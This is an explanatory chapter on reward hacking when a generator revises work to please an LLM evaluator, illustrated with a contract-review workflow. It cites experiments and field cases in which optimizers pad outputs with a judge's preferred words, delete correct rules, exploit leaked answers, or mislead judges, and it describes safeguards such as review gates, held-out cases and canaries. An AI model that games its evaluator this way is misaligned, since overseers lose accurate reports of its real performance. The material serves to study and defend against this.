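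## When the generator learns to please the evaluator

An evaluator's error rate on ordinary runs stops being a good guide once a generator starts revising its work to raise the evaluator's score. Suppose 20% of a workflow's runs are good, and the evaluator passes 90% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones. The generator then comes across a style of report, perhaps one that opens by stating that every clause was checked against the full contract, that gets 60% of bad runs passed. For every 100 runs, the figures change like this:

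| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 20 | 20 |
| Good runs passed | 18 | 18 |
| Bad runs passed | 16 | 48 |
| All runs passed | 34 | 66 |
| Share of passed runs that are good | 53% | 27% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 82% | 50% |

The pass rate has nearly doubled, but the workflow succeeds no more often than before. The evaluator is unchanged, but its verdicts are now right only half the time because the workflow produces more of the bad reports that the evaluator fails to recognize. A company that tested the evaluator before the first revision would still think it was right 82% of the time.

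The generator doesn't have to understand the evaluator's weakness for this to happen. It only has to keep the revisions that score higher.

### Intended reward and measured reward

In a framework paper on this problem, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the intended reward $R(x,y)$ as the true value of output $y$ for task $x$, and the measured reward $\hat{R}(x,y)$ as the score the evaluator gives it. Averaged over everything a system $\pi$ produces, these become $J(\pi)$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$, and the gap between them is

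$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

In the example, the intended reward $J$ stays at 0.20 while the measured reward $\hat{J}$ rises from 0.34 to 0.66, so the gap grows from 0.14 to 0.46. The evaluator already scored 0.14 too high before any revision, and reward hacking added the other 0.32. The clearest warning is a measured reward that rises while the intended reward falls, but the intended reward can also stay flat, as it does here. In practice, nobody can observe the intended reward directly. The closest the company can get is the lawyer's list, which can contain mistakes.

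For pass-or-fail verdicts, the gap follows from the evaluator's error rates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula that can be written as

$$g = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

where $a$ is the share of runs that are good, FPR is the share of bad runs that the evaluator passes, and FNR is the share of good runs that it fails. After the change of style, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46. Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. An evaluator can overrate a workflow that succeeds 20% of the time by as much as 80 percentage points, but it can overrate one that succeeds 95% of the time by only 5. A revision loop is therefore most exposed in its early rounds, when most runs still fail.

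### Which errors a search can exploit

A constant error, such as scoring every contract report 0.1 too high, is harmless when an evaluator only has to choose between reports, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Nor does the error grow with more searching. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this to detect hacking during training. It tracks the scores from the training judge and a stronger judge and checks whether they diverge, which a fixed bias in either judge cannot cause.

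The dangerous errors depend on something the generator can change, such as the tone of a report. Wahi illustrates this with five invented outputs:

| Output | Chance of appearing | Intended reward | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The evaluator is roughly right about the common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. If the system draws several candidates and returns the one with the highest measured reward, the averages work out as follows:

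| Candidates | Measured reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing among eight candidates more than doubles the intended reward. With 64, the rare overrated outputs appear often enough to be chosen most of the time, and with 1,000 the system nearly always returns output e. The measured reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop adding candidates.

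The pattern changes when the error falls on a common output, as in Wahi's second version, where the evaluator gives the worthless output a 0.90. Choosing between two candidates then lowers the intended reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Wahi also models a prompt edit as a limited adjustment that can shift the outputs only in one direction or the other. With this edit, the intended reward ends at 0.60 in the first version and 0.04 in the second. Limiting how far a generator can move protects against errors far from its usual output, but not errors close to it.

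Whether more optimization leads to more hacking depends on where the evaluator's errors are and whether the search runs into them, which is partly luck. Zhou trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts in five separate runs. In three of the runs, the share of answers it approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, the share did not rise.

### Choosing, rewriting and training

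Choosing among candidates, rewriting a prompt or workflow, and training a model's weights can all lead a generator to exploit the same evaluator error. Suppose the evaluator overrates contract reports that claim a full check, and the writer agent makes that claim in one report out of a thousand. A set of 16 reports will include at least one with the claim about 1.6% of the time, rising to about 63% for a set of 1,000. Selection can return only what the agents happen to write, and it doesn't change the agents.

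That limit offers little protection when plausible mistakes are common. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself, without running them. Without any training or prompt changes, choosing one program per problem by the judge's verdicts instead of at random raised the judge's approval rate from about 47% to 88%. The share of programs that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

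A rewritten prompt can spread the error much further. If the generator tells the writer to open every report by claiming a full check, the claim goes from one report in a thousand to the report on every contract the workflow reads from then on. The effects of such an edit are hard to predict by reading it, because an instruction's length is a poor guide to how much it will change a model's behavior.

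Training can make a behavior common even if it was previously too rare to find by sampling, and this change is harder to find and undo than a prompt edit.

These routes can also reinforce each other. A prompt edit makes the claim more frequent, selection then favors the reports that contain it, and a developer who later trains a model on those reports makes the habit permanent. Wahi declines to rank the routes by risk, which seems right, since a single prompt edit can introduce an exploit that a long training run never produces.

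### Three cases from production

Wahi's field report gives the most concrete cases in workflows like the contract example. It covers systems that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code, where one model rewrites an agent's prompt to raise its score, much as a generator does.

In the first case, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each defect with a human reviewer's. The optimizing model changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. Nothing in the record of earlier revisions had pointed the optimizer toward the judge's vocabulary. The original 23.1% may have been too low, because Wahi also found that the judge failed sound explanations that lacked an expected phrase. Part of the rise could therefore come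 from correcting those unfair failures.

The second case began with a bug in the software that imported the human reviewers' decisions. When certain text was missing from a record, the software marked the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment explained why it wasn't. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly flagged this, but the judge followed the wrong label and scored it as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score.

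In the third case, agents had access to stored answers and scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. Without that access, they scored 68.1%, or 32 of the 47. Across six suites, scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9% without access and were always 100% with it. The perfect score on the contract suite revealed the problem, because one of the 47 cases had a faulty reference answer that no honest reading of the contract would produce. Since no revision can improve on 100%, a loop would get no signal to repair the 14 real failures left after excluding the faulty case.

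Wahi also describes a milder problem that involved no shortcut. After tuning, a judge of code quality matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% of the other 39. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because people rated the 15 and a model rated the rest.

All of this is one author's account of private systems that nobody else can inspect or rerun. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, the pass rates come from single runs, and all the models came from one family. These examples show that such failures can happen in ordinary business use, but not how often they do.

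### What happens in controlled experiments

Researchers documented this pattern before anyone studied it in workflows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) examined models that learn to score well on a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model's score kept rising, while an independent measure of quality rose and then fell. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar divergence without any training. A language model revised essays using a model's feedback, and the evaluating model's scores diverged from those of human readers.

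More recent experiments use current methods and better controls. In Zhou's main experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted on separate test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's approval and accuracy did not widen, so the inflated approval came from training on the judge's verdicts.

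Accuracy was that low because Zhou had the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason first, it started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. This fits the formula, which limits the gap to 16 points at that accuracy. Capable models have less room to hack on easy tasks, but a workflow worth revising is usually failing at something, which leaves more room.

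In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) paired two small models with eight judges in twelve combinations. The judge's approval of answers to new questions rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on those questions never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, and in several combinations it collapsed. The worst judge eventually approved every answer from a model whose accuracy had fallen from 33% to 2%.

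Many of the approved answers look careful. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge accepted the answer.

Better judges were fooled less often: late in training, the best judge passed about half of the wrong answers, while the others passed 76% to 99%. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may be due more to the model or the short training than to the judges.

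Wang's results also show that rising accuracy during training can be misleading. Accuracy on the training questions rose in eleven of the twelve combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang checked four of these and found that the models had mostly become less random. They gave their usual answer more often, but that answer was hardly more likely to be right than before.

### Building a bias into the judge

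Neither experiment shows which of a judge's preferences the model exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge. The judge gave a bonus to answers with a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The team trained a small Qwen model on medical questions and, separately, on instructions with detailed requirements, then tested it on a benchmark for each.

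| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No added bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 | |
| Bonus for a set format | | 27.3 |

The bonus for particular words is a controlled version of Wahi's vocabulary case. The model trained with it still improved on medical questions, but about a third as much as with the ordinary judge, and it got worse on instructions. A company that saw only the medical result might conclude from the higher score that the judge was fine.

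No hacking appeared in the two settings with blank cells. The team suspects that the model almost never produced the rewarded feature in those settings, so training had little to reinforce. Where hacking did occur, it began between steps 68 and 478 of training. It tended to begin earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers, probably because training on good answers also made the feature more common. In the contract workflow, hacking would therefore be more likely to target a trait of good reports, such as detailed reasons for each flagged clause, than a strange phrase. An engineer would also take longer to notice that kind of hacking.

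### When the second judge is fooled too

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends checking the results with a different judge, because a system will probably over-optimize for the judge that drives its updates. This is a sound minimum precaution, but another language model may not be independent enough.

Wrong answers that a model has learned to pass off on one judge often get past others. After training against the Qwen judge, Zhou's model produced wrong answers that a Gemma judge accepted 92% of the time, up from 76%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Training against all three at once made things worse, since a fourth judge that had played no part in the training was then fooled 85% of the time, up from 56%. (Having a judge write its own answer before it assessed the model's removed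 nearly all of these errors, though this works only when the judge can solve the problem.)

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained models to score well with those judges. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the models approached the top score from their training judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

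With judges that reasoned before scoring, the models' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well. But when the team read the outputs, they found that one model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to ignore the user's request and mislead the judge about what a good answer would be. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the model beat the creative writing baseline about 90% of the time and outranked Gemini 2.5. Two strong judges from outside the training loop had approved a model that a person would have rejected after reading a handful of its outputs. A lawyer who reads a few reports after each round of revision might therefore be a better safeguard than a second evaluator.

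A fixed judge may contribute to reward hacking. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), reward hacking appeared when the judge stayed the same throughout training and fell substantially when the judge was trained as well.

### When the feedback brings real gains

An LLM judge's feedback can still improve a model. In the experiment with added biases, the ordinary judge raised the medical score by 4.6 points, and the official scores for Inherit-MAS rose even though its evaluator never received them.

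Wahi reports one gain on held-out cases, which were not used in optimization. On a suite of 100 contract cases, a round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of general improvement. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and a language model judged both groups. The similar gains make it less likely that the prompt was overfitted to the training cases, but a shortcut that exploited flaws in the judge would also raise both scores.

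Whether revision helps also seems to depend on how much there is left to improve. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert pictures of tables into web-page code and then revise each result seven times, using its own critiques. A program scored how closely each version matched the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and barely changed on 272 tables from other kinds of documents. Five other models, each tested on 100 tables, ranged from a gain of about 0.09 for one that started out poor to a loss of about 0.06 for one that started out good.

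The decline on financial tables probably wasn't reward hacking, although it looks like it. Kim repeated the process without the critiques, telling the model only to improve its work, and on the 99 tables that could be compared, the average fell by the same amount. The model was damaging good tables by rewriting them. For example, it turned a label in the first column into a heading across the whole table, which is tidier code but doesn't match the reference. But the judge failed to identify the better versions. Choosing the version it scored highest gave a slightly worse result on the financial tables than keeping the first version.

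*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the quality of the judge can matter. The team at Scale AI trained a Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. At intervals, the team had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

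The two models diverged in the same way on HealthBench, a separate set of medical tests. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

Even the better judge was limited by its criteria, which it applied fairly well. When the three leading models used the list of criteria to compare medical answers, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the list, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. An evaluator that scores contract reports mainly on the risks they mention would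 similarly push a generator to flag almost everything.

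## Rules for accepting a revision

Suppose the generator has written a new prompt for the contract workflow's checker, and the evaluator rates the result highly. The system still needs a rule for whether the new prompt replaces the old one. Mimosa uses the evaluator's average score. Developers can instead make acceptance a separate step that requires evidence the evaluator did not supply.

### PROCTOR's two approvals and a measurement

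Wahi built such a step into PROCTOR, a system designed after the failures in contract review and code rating. PROCTOR revises the prompt of a single agent. One model diagnoses the failed cases and another drafts a change, or patch, but neither can apply it. A coordinating agent, the only one with tools, applies patch $p$ to prompt $S$ only if

$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1$$

Here $M(p)$ is 1 if the patch passes four mechanical checks, and $T(p)$ is 1 if a third model, the reviewer, approves it. The coordinator then runs the patched prompt on the training cases and keeps it only if the measured pass rate $R$ has not fallen:

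$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

Two of the mechanical checks limit a patch to one new example and two changed instructions, or five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring. Another rejects text that tells the agent to read files or run commands. The last confirms that the patched prompt still loads and specifies the same output format.

The reviewer looks for problems that code can't detect, such as a rule that fits only the test cases. For example, a 24-month limit on initial terms is legitimate if it comes from company policy, but not if the drafting model inferred it from three failed contracts, even if the wording is identical.

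A patch must pass both the mechanical checks and the review. The reviewer's approval can't override a failed check, because the reviewer reads text that another model wrote to get the patch approved, and that text may sway its decision. The text can't change the result of a mechanical check, such as a count of the patch's edits. The checks can't replace the review either, because a bad patch can pass them.

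This order also saves money. On a suite of 100 contract cases, the diagnosis, drafting and review together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million. Salesforce's *Closing the Loop* describes a similar gate for a system that learns from engineers' comments on code. The gate allows at most five improvements and 100 changed lines per round, stops at any regression, and sends the draft to a person for review.

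### What PROCTOR stopped

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions in about fifty iterations across ten suites:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| Patch told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Patch added too many examples | 2 |
| Patch replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a case with an impossible reference answer | 1 |

The reviewer had approved all six patches that lowered pass rates, which is the best argument for measuring results. One of them lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This was probably a drop from eight passes to three, because the only suite that started at 88.9% had nine cases.

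Two of the other events, the patches with too many examples, are less impressive because they followed the drafting model's instructions, which allowed three examples when the check allowed one. The placeholder is a doubtful success because Wahi reports elsewhere that the software adopted that prompt and a person caught the placeholder. The count also leaves out patches that only the reviewer rejected, so it doesn't measure how much the reviewer contributes.

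Wahi acknowledges several remaining faults. The reviewer is a language model and makes the same kinds of mistakes as other judges. After a rejection, the drafting model can revise its patch up to three times with access to the reviewer's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the patch. The check for forbidden instructions detects only the phrasings on its list.

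A more serious weakness is that a language model also supplies many of the pass-or-fail verdicts behind $R$, so the pass rates can be wrong even though a fixed rule compares them. The patch that filled explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate, so it would have been accepted under that rule, and only the reviewer could have rejected it.

In another case, a clause had a prohibited 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the answer for missing the semicolon. Wahi lists this kind of error as having no mechanical remedy. Under this judge, a patch that taught the agent to flag stray semicolons would count as an improvement.

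### How many held-out cases are enough

A patch can raise the pass rate on training cases by fitting their peculiarities. PROCTOR therefore sets some cases aside before the first revision. The models that diagnose, draft and review never receive these held-out cases, and the coordinator reads only the overall pass rate on them. It issues a warning if the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set, so this check is unavailable for seven of the ten suites.

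Wahi's 10.5-point rise on held-out cases came from only two of 19. The standard error of a pass rate $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a pass rate of 70%, 19 cases give a standard error of 10.5 points, as large as the gain. Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because they face the same easy and hard contracts. But if only two cases changed and both improved, a patch with no real effect would produce that result one time in four.

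To detect a real gain 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company that tests each version on separate cases needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

cases per version, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new pass rates. The table starts from a pass rate of 70%. Its last column assumes that the revision breaks 5% of cases while fixing others.

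| Real gain | Separate cases, per version | Same cases for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,250 | 460 |
| 10 points | 290 | 150 |
| 20 points | 60 | 50 |

If a lawyer needs an hour to mark a contract, 460 contracts would take almost three months. At PROCTOR's rate of token use, running both versions on them would take hundreds of millions of tokens. Most companies will therefore be able to confirm only large improvements.

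Small improvements are common. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) argues that improving agents depends mainly on identifying which changes help. On one math benchmark, it found gains of 0.9, 1.3 and 3.9 points, and only the last was clearly different from zero.

PROCTOR keeps any patch that doesn't lower the pass rate, so it can accept harmful changes. With 81 training cases, it would accept a patch that on average fixes 5% of cases and breaks 10% about 15% of the time. Requiring a clear gain would stop more of these patches but also reject many small improvements.

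Counting clauses instead of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because clauses in the same contract tend to fail together, as they did when the parser lost the appendix. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured a similar effect in the logs of a business-analysis agent. They randomly split its users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves. The agent was the same for both halves, so every apparent regression was a false alarm.

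A test that treated each turn of conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Grouping turns by user and adjusting the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%. When faults were inserted into data from 1,136 users and 8,537 turns, the adjusted test detected a 3.2-point rise in failures 80% of the time. The original failure rate was 3.6%, so failures would have to nearly double for the test to detect the rise that reliably.

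### Why held-out cases wear out

The more revisions a company tests on the same held-out cases, the more likely it is to accept a useless one by chance. If a useless revision has a 5% chance of passing, then testing twenty independent ones gives a 64% chance that at least one passes. The accepted version is therefore selected partly for how well it fits those particular cases, even though the generator never reads them. The company could use one set for routine decisions and a second only once, to test the final workflow. Newly marked contracts can then replace the overused set.

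Choosing a version by its score on separate validation cases doesn't always improve results, either. *EvoSkill v2* (2026), which revises written instructions for agents, tests only the last version. In its experiments, choosing by validation score would not have done better overall. Choosing among versions did help Inherit-MAS, so a company should check whether selection improves its own workflow before spending much on it.

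Held-out cases also do not protect against a faulty reference answer or scorer. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) studied a system that uses feedback to improve the software tests it writes. The feedback seemed to raise fault detection by 10.6 and 13.4 points for two models when the tests were judged against one reference program, but the changes were 0.0 and −1.5 points when the same tests were judged against several accepted programs. Adding one program revealed most of the error. In the contract workflow, having a second lawyer mark a few of the same contracts might reveal more than having the first lawyer mark many new ones.

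### Test cases that nobody should pass

The faulty contract case that exposed the leaked answers required the agent to flag a period in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases like this one and calls them canaries. A perfect score on a suite containing a canary triggers a search for leaked answers before the system accepts any revision.

A canary is easy to write, but it has to be impossible to pass without cheating. If the reference answer only requires flagging a harmless clause, a workflow that flags all forty clauses will pass honestly. A better reference answer would include a made-up risk code that appears nowhere in the contract or the instructions. A program should check for the code, because a lenient judge might pass the case by mistake. The company should also leave the canary out of the failures it sends to the generator, which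 might otherwise try for several rounds to fix that failure.

A canary can detect a leak that nobody anticipated, but not every kind of cheating. An agent with access to the answers could fail the canary on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen. An agent that only imitates the judge's vocabulary would also fail the canary and so go undetected.

### Accepting a new evaluator

The evaluator sometimes needs revision too, for example when the lawyer finds that it treats automatic renewal as harmless. Changing the evaluator during a search makes scores hard to compare, since a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 could come from a better workflow or a more lenient evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) keeps the evaluator fixed within each stage of the search and replaces it only between stages. *Elmes* (2026), a system that develops grading criteria for education,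 keeps a small, fixed set of answers and rescores them whenever the criteria change. A large change in those scores suggests that the standard has changed.

A new evaluator also has to be better than the old one. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build evaluators from small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. In the contract workflow, one detector might look for missing pages and another for clauses flagged without a reason. A search tries combinations of detectors, favoring those that agree with ten reference items and with the consensus on unlabeled outputs. A second reference set, not used in the search, provides an independent check.

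The agent's written skills and the evaluator improve together. On programming, database queries and report writing, this arrangement achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same process achieved when given correct answers or the best available scoring guide. Without the safeguards tied to the reference items, the search settled on a detector that found nothing useful. This failure is predictable because detectors that pass everything agree perfectly.

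The reference items did not prevent reward hacking. On the report-writing task, the skills came to exploit the scoring guide until a separate judge caught the problem and the team added a detector. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. This supports the repair, but the evidence is a language model's judgment.

A company should also check that correcting one fault in an evaluator doesn't create another. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 evaluators that monitor an AI product for schools. Only 0.6% of their warnings were correct. The team softened the scoring guides, chose a suitable model for each evaluator, and required repeated judgments to agree before an evaluator raised a warning.

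The share of correct warnings rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures. That set was necessary because an evaluator could eliminate false alarms by never warning anyone. But it contains only the worst failures, so it doesn't show how many milder ones the evaluators now miss with the softer guides.

### Separating evidence from the score

Ren and Ahn make evaluators easier to correct by dividing the work between a model and code. The model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply reaches a conclusion, and cites its evidence. The code then calculates scores from those answers using fixed rules. Developers can change a rule and recalculate old results without running the model again.

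Two Claude models judged the same 259 replies. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies rather than the judges, was 0.86 with the new method and 0.81 when each model gave a single mark from 1 to 5. For the outcomes of whole conversations, kappa was 0.81 with the rules and 0.63 without them. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its reply scores left out two of the eight questions after the models disagreed too often about them.

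These figures measure agreement, which can be high when both models lack the same evidence. To save money, the first version of the system gave the models only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. When they received the full text of 20 reports, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share of reports judged free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%.

Fixed rules can also be wrong. One rule searched for a Chinese word meaning "human", but 87% of its matches were the term for artificial intelligence, which begins with the same characters. The team could see the mistake in the code and correct it. The system's rules for accepting new versions of the agent have been tested only on simulated changes, because the team's proposed fixes are not yet live.

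### What an audit should include

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, the guidance recommends scoring the same output several times to check consistency, and comparing the judges' verdicts with experts' verdicts using a measure that corrects for chance. It also recommends using separate judges for separate criteria and having at least two models score the same output.

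The first two recommendations are sound, but agreement between models does not show that the models are right, as Ding argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (2026), Podkopaev recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Labels from people can be more useful than additional judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, used five labeled datasets to estimate and correct each judge's bias. This reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best group of 14 models. A company with a limited budget should therefore probably pay its lawyer to label more runs before paying for another judge.

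*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for documenting an evaluator. The questions cover whether developers tested its validity and reliability, whether they changed the criteria during tuning, why they stopped tuning, and how they plan to maintain or retire it. The question about stopping is especially useful because a team can keep adjusting an evaluator until it gives the results they want. Developers need to repeat their tests when the underlying model changes, since the same prompt may then produce different scores.

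### When no fixed rule can check the task

Suppose the company also wants a workflow to write negotiation advice. A program can check whether the advice cites real clauses, but not whether the advice is wise. Two good lawyers might also write very different advice, so the acceptance rule has to rely on judgment.

In *SelfEvoSkill* (2026), evaluators compare runs with and without a revised skill, and a single report that the skill did harm blocks the revision. A majority vote settles other disagreements. The veto protects a workflow that already works, but an evaluator that often wrongly reports harm could block every improvement.

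*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) uses separate rules for accepting revisions to the agent and to its evaluator. A reviewer adopts a new evaluator only if it prefers the new evaluator's findings to the old one's on the same outputs, regardless of which it reads first. A new version of the agent has to win with its own output, so it gets no credit when the evaluator chooses an older one. The evaluator can inspect the files and application data that the agent changed, but neither it nor the reviewer sees reference answers.

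The team tested this on 600 office tasks and used the benchmark's scorer only after the system had chosen its final outputs:

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% |
| Revising the agent but not the evaluator | 35.4% |
| Revising both | 37.0% |
| A different search that used benchmark scores | 42.6% |

Most of the gain over one attempt came from making more attempts and choosing among them. Revising the evaluator added 1.6 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs of the full system. The last row suggests that reliable feedback still adds several points, although that search differed in other ways too.

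The lawyer could compare the old and new versions of the negotiation advice on 20 contracts without knowing which is which. If the versions were equally good, the new one would win 15 or more of the comparisons only about 2% of the time. Twenty comparisons are too few to reliably detect a small improvement, but the company loses little by keeping the old workflow if the result is unclear.
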